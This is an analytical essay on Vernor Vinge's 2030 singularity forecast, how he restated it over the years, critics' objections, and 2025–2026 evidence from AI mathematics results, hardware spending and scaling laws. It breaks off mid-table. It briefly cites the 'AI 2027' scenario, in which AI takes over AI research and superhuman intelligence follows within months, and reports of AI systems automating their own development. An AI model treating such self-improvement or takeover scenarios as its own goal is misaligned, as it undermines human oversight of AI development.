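# Vernor Vinge on the singularity, 2000 to 2024

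## The 2030 forecast and how Vinge restated it

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, and the first person to bring the idea of a technological singularity to a wide audience. He used the term for the creation, through technology, of greater-than-human intelligence, and he held that people living before that event cannot understand what will happen after it. Vinge taught at San Diego State University from 1972, first mathematics and then computer science, and retired in 2000 to write full time. Three of his novels and two of his novellas won Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Interviewers asked him over the next 25 years whether he had changed his mind, and he never changed his forecast of the date.

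### What Vinge meant by the singularity

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the word in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He made the full statement in March 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993) gave the cause of the change as "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence". He listed four ways this could happen, only one of which was AI in the usual sense. Computers might "wake up". Large networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

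For Vinge, the singularity required superhuman minds, not just fast progress. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported a conversation with John von Neumann about how ever-accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

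Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater mind would run the what-ifs faster still, and could use them to work out how to build an even greater mind in less time. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". If nobody builds the first superhuman mind, the loop never starts. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, includes a March 2008 conversation in which Vinge also said that if nobody makes or becomes something smarter than a human, progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen.

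The claim that the aftermath is unknowable also rests on intelligence, not speed. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2012 Lightspeed interview, Vinge said that Mark Twain, brought forward by time machine, would understand the twenty-first century within a day or two, but a goldfish never would, however patiently someone explained it. Vinge liked to repeat the roboticist Hans Moravec's objection that the change is unintelligible only to those who stay as they are, and that Moravec intended to "ride that curve". Vinge granted the point, telling Orban that the unintelligibility may be moot if people become smarter along the way.

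### The 1993 wording

The 1993 essay contains two dated claims, which people often treat as one. Vinge opened the abstract with the first: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." That meant by 2023, and he added that the human era would end soon afterwards. The second comes a page later: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

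Vinge added the second sentence because of a joke about the field. He had just written that he believed the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would occur during the next thirty years, and the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for the last thirty years. A forecast that is always thirty years off can never be proved wrong, so Vinge set his limit at a specific year, 2030, which allowed seven more years than the thirty he had just named. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, has no abstract and therefore lacks the line about "technological means".

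The two claims need different tests. The 2023 claim is about the means, which can exist for years before anyone uses them, and it is hard to say what observation in 2023 would have settled whether they existed. The 2030 claim is about the event itself, but it is less precise than it looks because Vinge said only that a later date would surprise him and gave no probability. Some people are surprised when something with a one-in-five chance happens, and others only when the chance was one in fifty. A singularity in 2034 would therefore have surprised Vinge, but nobody could calculate how wrong he had been from what he wrote.

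Vinge based the range on progress in computer hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. The curve is usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, later a founder of the chipmaker Intel. Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and he later changed the interval to two years. People also use the term loosely for any exponential growth in computing power. Vinge reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with Hans Moravec that hardware as powerful as a human brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

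At one doubling every two years, a factor of 1,000 takes about ten doublings, or 20 years, and ends in 2012. A factor of ten billion takes 33 doublings and ends around 2058. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 therefore fits inside the majority's range but is badly wrong if the second minority was right. In that case, he wrote, "we might never see a Singularity", because hardware improvement would level off before machines became powerful enough. He also expected software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware was well past the power of the brain.

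### The restatements

The earliest known restatement is from a 1997 interview, which More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge said that his estimates had not changed, though he gave the lower date as 2004, which looks like a slip. He added that he did not regard the event "as being a certainty". In 2000, he said on the radio programme *Fresh Air* that Moore's law led to a crossover point at which computers would match people in intellectual power, "assuming someone can program them". Sandomir quotes the remark in the *New York Times* obituary, *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79* (2024).

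Vinge later came to seriously doubt that assumption about programming. In 2003 he annotated the 1993 essay, and the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* later reprinted it with his notes as Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013). He wrote beside the dates that he still found the range "reasonable". But he also wrote that the original essay had missed what he now considered the strongest argument against a singularity, that engineers might build hardware with all the power required and never learn to organise it into anything superhuman. He proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that power doubled every two years, software would improve by the same fixed amount every two years, and exponential growth in chips would not produce a runaway. In the interview with Blaschke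 that year, he said of the singularity, "It may not happen at all."

From 2007, Vinge qualified his date for the singularity with the risk of catastrophe instead of doubts about software. He still had those doubts, which fill much of a talk he gave that year on what to expect if there is no singularity. The talk was at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Even there, according to the summary in Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, he began by calling a singularity within the next few decades the most likely outcome. In "Signs of the Singularity", an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2008, he stood by 2030 provided that the world avoided "showstopping catastrophes".

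In October 2009 an interviewer for the science-fiction convention Norwescon read Vinge his sentence about having the technological means within thirty years and asked whether things were still on track at roughly the halfway point. Vinge answered with his other claim, that he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030, and said, "I think we're 'on track'." He did not defend the 2023 date for the means in any of his known restatements.

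Vinge gave the most careful version of the forecast in his notes for a July 2010 talk to a conference of AI practitioners (Vinge, 2010). He wrote that his friends kept asking "are we on schedule?", and he answered that the singularity was still "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future", on the 1993 timetable. This is a weaker claim than saying he would be surprised if it didn't happen by 2030. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 40% chance, a singularity 30%, and two other non-catastrophic futures 15% each. That person could agree with Vinge's 2010 statement and still expect to reach 2031 without a singularity.

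A year later Vinge returned to the firmer wording. He told Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that barring "catastrophes such as world nuclear war," he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. In July 2012 the education futurist John Moravec (not the roboticist Hans Moravec) quoted him in *The Singularity and schools* as "still where I was in my 1993 essay" and reported that his forecast was still 2030.

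The last of the series, Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), appeared in *Think:Act*, the consultancy's business magazine. In it, Vinge added a new condition to his forecast. "If such a development is possible", he said, he would be surprised not to have seen it by 2030. He said that only the civilisation-ending catastrophes people already worry about could prevent or postpone it.

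Vinge kept the year but changed the provisos around it. A world nuclear war would be obvious, and everyone would agree that it voided the forecast. Without one, the forecast would stand as made. The proviso "if such a development is possible" weakens the forecast much more. If 2031 arrived with no war and no singularity, no one could tell from that alone whether superhuman intelligence was impossible or merely late, and a defender of the forecast could always say it was impossible. This proviso was not really new, since the 1993 essay includes the sentence "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" and a page on why it might not. In 2018 Vinge moved the condition into the same sentence as the date. The rest of his 2018 answer is bolder than what he had written in 2003, because it leaves no room for a singularity that is possible but delayed by bad software.

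Each year that passed without the singularity should have made Vinge somewhat less confident that it would come by 2030. He gave no probabilities, but invented ones show the size of the effect. Suppose a forecaster gave the event a 90% chance of happening between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly over those years, and a 10% chance of happening later or never. If it had not happened by the start of 2018, the chance of later or never would have risen to about 19%. That is nearly double, though perhaps still low enough that missing 2030 would be a surprise. The rise would be smaller for someone who had always expected the event late in the period, as Vinge's remarks about software arriving after hardware suggest he did. He also thought the evidence supported his forecast. In 2010 he noted that the fastest computers had reached petaflops (a thousand trillion calculations a second), in line with Hans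 Moravec's projection.

No later statement of the date is known. The podcaster Mark Pesce interviewed Vinge in 2019 and ran the interview again two days after Vinge's death, but the episode description in Pesce's *VALE* (2024) mentions the goldfish and no year. Vinge had largely withdrawn by then. His own list of talks and essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, stops in 2013. His last published story was a very short one in *Nature* in 2017, according to Black Gate's *Vernor Vinge, October 2, 1944 — March 20, 2024* (2024).

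### What would count

Vinge's description of the event he was forecasting also varied. In 1993 it was "greater than human intelligence", and he did not specify in what respects it had to be greater. In 2003 he described to Blaschke beings smarter than humans "in every way we think of humans being smart and creative", and the 2010 notes describe creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". In 2018 he returned to a less specific description, "the rise, via technology, of superhuman intelligence". He does not seem to have thought of these as different positions. When Blaschke asked whether his conception had changed since the early 1980s, he said it had not in any substantial way.

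The difference matters a lot for judging the forecast. A machine that does better mathematics than any living mathematician but can't reliably read a wall clock would arguably meet the 1993 wording. It would not meet the 2003 or 2010 wording, under which a single human advantage is enough to disqualify it. The 1993 essay also includes a looser standard, "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind of human quality that runs much faster. Vinge doubted that speed alone amounts to much, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight, but he still called such a mind superhuman. He also told John Moravec that all the world's networked embedded processors, which he called a "digital Gaia", would qualify "as an ensemble".

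Read that loosely, the forecast could come true by default, because the internet and its billions of users already solve problems that no individual could. In the 1993 essay Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence", and he plainly did not think that the singularity had arrived. For him, beating people on tests was not enough, and the runaway had to follow. He wrote in the essay that the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible for it, but in an interview in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be "very obvious"*, he said that the event itself would be easy to recognise.

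### The obituaries

Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). The obituary writers disagreed about whether his forecast had come true. Sandomir quoted the line about technological means within thirty years and commented, "That prediction has not come true". Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died* used the same line as evidence that his visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year".

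Neither verdict holds up well. Sandomir treated a claim about how the singularity would come about as a claim about whether it would happen. Popular Science pointed to rapid recent advances in AI, which are not superhuman intelligence, and conceded a few lines later that critics had argued, often convincingly, that even general human-level AI remained out of reach. That concession rules out a singularity as Vinge defined it. Better evidence of his foresight is the novelist John Scalzi's remark, quoted in Popular Science, that the idea had become so widespread it no longer felt as if anyone had invented it. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that the notion would become "a commonplace". Neither obituary mentions 2030, the date he had continued to defend, which was still more than six years away.

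## The case for superhuman intelligence by 2030, and its critics

Vinge made his fullest argument for the forecast in "Signs of the Singularity", a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*. The essay closed the magazine's special report, *The Singularity*. People who thought he was wrong wrote much of the rest of the report, and he answered two of them by name.

### Five routes and a shoreline

The essay lists five ways to reach superhuman intelligence, and Gizmodo reprinted the list in *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. Four come from the 1993 essay: AI, intelligence amplification (IA), biomedical improvement of the brain, and the internet together with its users. The fifth is Digital Gaia, which Vinge told Richard Marshall in an interview for *3:AM Magazine* he had mentioned only in passing in 1993.

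On the AI route, researchers build a superhuman mind in a computer. IA makes people more intelligent by coupling them closely to computers. Vinge (2012), in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit, said he could already pass for an expert on cinema, provided nobody saw or heard him typing. For Vinge, the coupling would be close enough when the interface returned answers as fast as a person remembers something. The biomedical route works on the brain directly. Vinge expected drugs for the intellect to become a bigger problem than drugs for athletes.

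On the internet route, the superhuman being is humanity combined with its networks, computers and databases. Vinge's example in 2012 was a project that asked the public to help sort a large scientific data set. The organisers expected the work to take a year, but the volunteers finished in 100 hours. On the Digital Gaia route, each embedded device is fairly simple, but it can identify and locate itself and communicate with nearby devices. Once such devices were in everything, Vinge said, "reality itself would wake up". He guessed that the world was about 5% of the way there.

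Vinge wrote in 1993 that having several possible ways to create superhuman intelligence was a reason for confidence that it would happen. In his talk notes *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he called the range of projects one of his strongest arguments. He counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers working on the various routes, many of whom did not know they were part of the effort.

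The strength of this argument depends on whether the routes are independent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of the five routes has a 20% chance of succeeding by 2030, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Suppose instead that every route needs the same kind of software, that people have only a 50% chance of learning to write it, and that each route has an independent 40% chance if they do. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 46%.

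Vinge said in 2012 that the paths to superhuman intelligence "all involve computation, usually at very intense levels". The biomedical route depends on computers least, since it needs them mainly for analysing biological data, and he left it off his lists in both 2010 and 2012. Having several routes still makes success more likely than having one, but five routes that depend on the same technology improve the chances much less than five independent ones would.

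Vinge described progress in AI with an image borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do are dry land and machines are a rising sea. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the twentieth century only an archipelago remained. Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe. His question puts some pressure on sceptics to name a task that machines won't master and explain why. But the image gives no reason to expect that machines will keep improving, and no measure of how hard the remaining tasks are. Vinge knew that machines master the easier tasks first. When Marshall raised the limits of chess computers, Vinge added that IBM's Watson, which had won *Jeopardy!*, also fell well short of people's general abilities. He found the question of what would be left at the end, if anything, extraordinarily interesting.

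### The hardware estimate

The 2030 date depends heavily on when computers would match the raw power of the brain. In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science journalist John Horgan (2008) sets out the usual estimate of that power in order to attack it. In this estimate, the brain has about 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion (10^15) synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Each synapse handles about ten signals a second. If every signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10^15 × 10 = 10^16 operations a second.

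Hans Moravec's earlier figure was lower. In 1988 he estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and projected that hardware able to support roughly human performance would exist by 2010. Supercomputers compare with Horgan's figure as follows.

| Machine | Operations per second | Compared with 10^16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Gene/P at Argonne National Laboratory, 2008 | 5 × 10^14 | 5% |
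| Blue Gene/P, largest version on offer in 2008 (no buyer yet) | 3 × 10^15 | 30% |
| Jaguar, the world's fastest in June 2010 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 18% |
| El Capitan, the world's fastest in November 2025 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 180 times |

The hardware of 2010 was more than enough by Moravec's 1988 figure but fell short of Horgan's by a factor of nearly six. Japan's K computer closed that gap in 2011, when it passed 10^16.

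Nobody knows which figure is right. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, his 2016 Scientific American update of the article, Horgan reports that neurons in the prefrontal cortex and similar regions fire only once or twice a second on average. If all the brain's neurons fired at that rate, the total would drop to between 1 and 2 × 10^15, about what Jaguar could do. But the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that the brain also processes information through genes and hormones, at scales above and below the single neuron, which could raise the total by many orders of magnitude. Moore's law takes about 20 years to deliver each factor of 1,000, so estimates of 10^13 and 10^19 would put the date of parity 40 years apart, longer than Vinge's 25-year window.

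In 2012 Vinge said that the estimate of the brain's power and the estimate from Moore's law were both "highly dubious", and that not knowing what software was needed made the uncertainty worse. He nevertheless repeated his 2010 view that the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. That belief is reasonable on such evidence, but the evidence doesn't justify surprise if the singularity arrived in 2035.

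### Nordmann on extrapolation

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, objected to extrapolating from past trends. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he starts by denying that technological progress is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. Computers had improved enormously, but people had walked on the moon "with little to come of it".

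Vinge opened his 1993 essay with the acceleration of technology, but his argument does not depend on general acceleration. It requires only one line of technology to reach superhuman minds, even if everything else stands still until then.

In his better argument, Nordmann grants the acceleration but asks why anyone should expect it to continue or spread. Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to meet it, and even they expected it to hit physical limits. Enthusiasts extended it indefinitely and then applied the same curve to biology and cognitive science. Nordmann's example was the brain–machine interface. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. On the enthusiasts' reasoning, such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. But sending those few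 bits took great concentration, and removing that obstacle would require knowing far more about how particular thoughts relate to brain activity.

Vinge conceded in his essay that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasts invites embarrassment. He claimed only that two trends made the singularity possible. One was life's long tendency towards greater complexity, which humans had begun to extend by building tools that help them think. The other was the improvement of computer hardware, which he expected to continue as long as programmers kept finding profitable uses for it. This is a fair defence of the possibility, but it undermines the date. Vinge had taken 2030 from the hardware trend, and if trends can't support a forecast, he needed another reason to be surprised if superhuman intelligence hadn't arrived by then.

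### Horgan on the neural code

Horgan's main objection was about software. Even if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, neuroscientists don't know the neural code, meaning the rules by which electrical spikes in neurons become perceptions, memories and intentions. The oldest proposal is a rate code, in which only the number of spikes matters, so the patterns 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing because each has three spikes. In a temporal code the timing matters too, so the two patterns mean different things and the same neurons carry much more information. Other proposals involve many neurons firing together. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Horgan that there might be no universal principle.

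Rose thought that deciphering the neural code would not be enough to read a mind. He imagined a machine that could record everything happening in his brain as he watched a red bus come down the street. The record would not reveal what he felt, because his response depended on his whole history, including a childhood incident when a bus nearly ran him over. To interpret it, scientists would need a lifetime of such recordings and an account of the experiences that went with them.

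This is a strong case against uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, and Vinge largely agreed with it. Asked about uploads at the 2012 summit, he said that perfect brain scans would take breakthroughs "radically different from anything that we can point our finger at". Uploading isn't one of Vinge's five routes, though. Horgan assumed that most versions of the singularity involve boosting brains with electronics, but a machine that reaches superhuman intelligence by its own method doesn't need the brain's code.

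### Brooks on computation, and four tests

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, agreed with Vinge more than the other critics did. He held that people are machines and that engineers should in principle be able to build their equals out of silicon and steel, but he doubted whether computation is the right description of what brains do. Brooks (2008), in *Computation as the Ultimate Metaphor*, accepts that living things are entirely mechanisms. But he wrote that earlier metaphors for the brain "have not stood the test of time", a line quoted in BCS's *Deus ex machina a convenient metaphor*, and he doubted that the computer would last either. Brooks (2021), in *Cognition without Computation*, was still doubtful, writing that "Human cognition might have nothing whatsoever to do with computation."

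For example, a pendulum is a mechanism whose swing a computer can calculate, but the pendulum itself isn't calculating anything. If thinking is like that, counting the brain's operations per second measures the wrong thing.

Vinge replied that if researchers were profoundly wrong about the nature of thought, this could be a showstopper, but that the research that might lead to a singularity covers much more than formal computation. This is hard to reconcile with his remark four years later that all the paths involve intense computation. Others have given better answers. The New York Times opinion piece *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* argues that the standard arguments against the comparison are weak and that critics have offered far too little in its place. Brooks himself later compared machines and minds to aeroplanes and birds, allowing that machines might reach human abilities by means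 not copied from humans.

Those abilities are the more useful part of his case, because people can check them. In the 2008 issue he named four that any truly intelligent machine would need:

- the object recognition of a 2-year-old
- the language of a 4-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old
- the social understanding of an 8-year-old

He thought building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100, and he strongly suspected truly intelligent machines would not come before 2030. He also expected them to improve gradually, generation by generation, whereas Vinge's essay describes an experiment that might change the world "in just a matter of hours".

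Brooks explained each ability in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV* (2018). A 2-year-old who sees a giraffe once, in a drawing or as a stuffed toy, will recognize giraffes in any form from then on, and can see that a rock would do as a chair. A 4-year-old can follow a conversation among several people in a noisy room, and knows from tone and gaze who is speaking to whom. A 6-year-old can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and pick up a cat. An 8-year-old who watches someone move a toy from box A to box B while its owner is out of the room knows that the owner will look in box A. Brooks insisted that these were levels of general competence, for people to judge over long acquaintance with a machine. He didn't want anyone to turn them into tests that a system could pass without having the competence.

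The magazine also polled ten scientists and technologists. Only three expected a singularity within 70 years, according to *The Singularity* (2008), a blogger's summary of the issue. Gordon Moore was sceptical. He couldn't say exactly why, but he doubted that machines would match everything evolution had produced, including fingers. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps soon, but no runaway growth in intelligence. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and that exponential growth always runs out of resources. This objection challenges Vinge's assumption that each new mind would build the next one faster.

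### The rapture of the nerds

Some critics thought the singularity was religion in disguise. Glenn Zorpette, an editor at the magazine, called his introduction "Waiting for the Rapture", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. Horgan ended his article by calling the singularity "the rapture for nerds", a phrase he later credited to the novelist Ken MacLeod. Zorpette supported the comparison by observing that the enthusiasts predicted fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short" that they might live for ever themselves.

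In his 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that anyone who popularises the singularity will meet this question. He answered that if Digital Gaia resembled any religion, it would be animism, the belief that ordinary objects have spirits, rather than a religion of apocalypse. He found religious analogies in all directions, which he attributed to technology having reached the deepest questions about mind. His good-humoured answer doesn't address the convenient timing.

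Vinge could have made a better defence. Zorpette was aiming at the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped to live long enough to live for ever. Vinge did not forecast that for himself. He would have been 86 at the end of 2030, and in his 1993 essay he worried at length about what would become of people. He told Marshall that most people would feel warmly about a singularity 100,000 years away, but were unsettled by the chance of its coming before they retired. In any case, wanting something to happen is a reason to check the forecast more carefully, but the forecast can still be right.

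### The dispute in 2026

Signs of a singularity have appeared since the novelist Bruce Sterling wrote in a commentary for Edge that "All the symptoms are absent". He thought machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and that may still be true.

Vinge had told Marshall that on the IA route, you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann conjecture, a famous claim about the prime numbers, that seemed as obvious as balancing a cheque book. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. These results are better evidence for the AI route than for IA, in which the human's own understanding grows.

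The models' success at mathematics also bears on the arguments of Horgan and Brooks. The models run on ordinary digital computers, and companies built them without waiting for neuroscientists to decipher the neural code. Computation is evidently enough for hard mathematics, even if brains do something other than compute.

Brooks's four tests look much better than his metaphor. Horgan wrote in 2008 that computers still couldn't tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. AI models can now name most everyday objects in a photograph, but their makers train them on many millions of pictures, whereas Brooks's 2-year-old needs to see only one giraffe. That makes it hard to tell whether a right answer reflects the general competence Brooks asked for or familiarity with similar pictures.

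Machines have gained most in language. Chatbots easily handle incomplete sentences, hypotheticals and long conversations, at least in writing, but written exchanges don't test whether they can follow several speakers across a noisy room. They can also answer a written version of the story about the two boxes. Brooks would not accept that as social understanding, because a system can learn the answer to a well-known puzzle from text.

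Dexterity remains the clearest shortfall. Robots have worked in car factories for decades, but engineers arrange production lines to suit them. Vinge set a harder test in 2012, when he said that a robot able to clean a bachelor's bathroom, with nothing prepared in advance, would nearly convince him that the singularity had arrived. Household robots cannot yet do this. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, an article about Brooks's criticisms, describes a $20,000 home robot whose makers planned to have employees control it remotely when it could not do a task itself.

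The hardware argument has turned out to be incomplete. If training a leading AI model takes about 10^26 operations, a brain running at Horgan's 10^16 a second would take about 320 years to perform that many, and a 30-year-old's brain has performed about a tenth of them. On that assumption, the old estimate wasn't absurd as a guide to the scale of machine needed. But supercomputers passed 10^16 in 2011 and nothing dramatic followed at once, because people still had to invent the methods. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same point in the magazine's poll, where he denied that processing power alone would solve the problem.

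### Forecasts on both sides of 2030

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superhuman intelligence follows within months. Vinge expected AI to improve itself in this way, and the scenario's timing falls within the period he predicted.

Brooks is at the other extreme. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he says that in surveys about human-level AI he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert does. The AI researcher Ege Erdil is closer to the middle. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

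The 2027 and 2040 forecasts differ less than their dates suggest, because they are for different events. AI can replace AI researchers without being able to do physical work, which full automation presumably includes. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. That event is much more like the one in *AI 2027* and the one Vinge had in mind.

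## What Vinge expected if the singularity did not happen

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco on 15 February 2007, Vinge (2007) described what might come instead of a singularity. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He considered the alternative because planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal if the singularity never happens, whereas a singularity would leave long-term thinkers with little to do.

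Vinge (2005) had explained the method two years earlier to USENIX, an association of computing professionals. He warned against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He preferred to work out several extreme but credible futures and then watch for signs of each. He admitted that some surprises would fit none of them.

Three of Vinge's four scenarios depend on what happens to exponential growth in hardware. It can collapse, for example if an electromagnetic pulse destroys the chips everything depends on. It can level off, a future he called "Legacy Software Forever". Or it can continue until it produces a singularity. In the fourth scenario, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. The advice is hard to reconcile with his 2030 forecast, which he had based on a hardware trend, but it explains how he could argue the opposite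 case without changing his mind.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

In the Long Now talk, Vinge develops the scenario in which growth levels off. The scenario starts with a failure to find the software for a superhuman mind, so programming remains a branch of engineering. Customers buy faster machines and commission bigger systems to use them. These systems fail more spectacularly, until money can no longer hide the failures and the projects have to be abandoned. Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the talk, mentions projects at the FBI and the American tax service that had already failed in this way. Vinge expected the worst failures in fully automated systems. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point.

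Buyers then lose interest in faster chips that nobody can properly use. Manufacturers improve them more slowly, and Moore's law stops with no physical barrier in sight. Materials research stalls too, partly because it depends on new generations of computers. Data storage and other simple, regular hardware stagnate last, leaving people with superb entertainment and enormous databases that no software can exploit. Hopes that depended on AI also fail, including nanotech assemblers, which would build objects molecule by molecule. Vinge called the early decades of this future the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040 still asking where the singularity was.

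In 1993, the reason Vinge gave for hardware leveling off was that engineers would fail to automate the design of better chips. In a conference talk in September 2005, he added weak demand as a second reason (Vinge, 2005). This makes the scenario easier to check, because outsiders can see what customers spend.

### Murphy's Counterpoint as a formula

The half-serious law that Vinge had proposed in 2003, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, describes how badly software might lag. If H is the power of the hardware, E the greatest effectiveness that any software can get out of it, and k a constant, then:

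E = k × log H

If k is 1 and logarithms are to base 10, hardware of 10^3 units gives an effectiveness of 3. Doubling that to 6 requires 10^6 units, and doubling it again to 12 requires 10^12. At the pace of Moore's law, the first doubling takes about 20 years and the second about 40. The exact figures depend on the unit chosen for hardware, but in any unit each tenfold increase in hardware adds the same amount of effectiveness.

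Murphy's Counterpoint does not rule out a superhuman machine. If such a machine needs an effectiveness of 9, then 10^9 units of hardware are enough. A runaway after that is much harder, because each new mind needs ten times the hardware of the last one to achieve the same gain. The rule is therefore a better argument against an intelligence explosion than against superhuman intelligence. It would stop Moore's law only if customers responded to poor returns by buying less hardware.

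### The symptoms in 2026

Vinge's first symptom, that software would remain a matter of software engineering, has largely failed to appear. In his 2003 notes, he feared that people would never master the biological models that might let them teach machines instead of programming them. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, an idea from biology, and developers train them on data. The models also write software, including software for their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the work of building AI.

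AI tools have increased coding activity much more than the amount of finished software. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that suggest code as the developer types, 140% with agents that write alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work alone. Developers using AI produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affected releases, so it is probably fairer to compare the 30% rise in releases with the 140% rise in coding activity. More new apps also appeared in the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

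This looks a little like the "software bloat with less and less payoff" that Vinge had told USENIX to watch for, but the cause is different. In his scenario, people try to build large programs and fail. Demirer and colleagues instead blame the human work of reviewing, testing and releasing code, which has not sped up. They expect better AI to ease some of that bottleneck.

Failed projects are poor evidence either way because they were already common in 2007, so only a marked increase would count. The dream of building nanotech assemblers has so far failed.

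The demand for hardware is the clearest evidence against the scenario, in which Vinge imagined manufacturers slowing down for lack of customers. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecast a further rise of 75% in 2026. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The agency was concerned about whether power grids and equipment suppliers could keep up.

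Electricity use is only a rough guide to demand for better chips, since a company can also use more power by buying more of the same chips. The spending could also stop. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that growth is sensitive to market sentiment and investors' expected returns. If those returns disappoint, Vinge's sequence could still begin, but later and with far more powerful hardware already in place.

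### Scaling laws and the logarithm

Murphy's Counterpoint has held up better than the scenario around it. AI developers rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance tends to improve by a predictable amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, though this is not guaranteed to continue.

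Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows how much computing power the improvement takes. In OpenAI's tests of its o1 model on difficult school mathematics, accuracy rose nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, which fits Murphy's Counterpoint. An influential 2020 study by OpenAI researchers found a slightly different relationship. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts text, and halving it took about a million times the computing power. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, it grows as the twentieth root of computing power. The two rules compare as follows, starting from 10^3 units of hardware.

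| Effectiveness | Hardware under Murphy's Counterpoint | Hardware under the 2020 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
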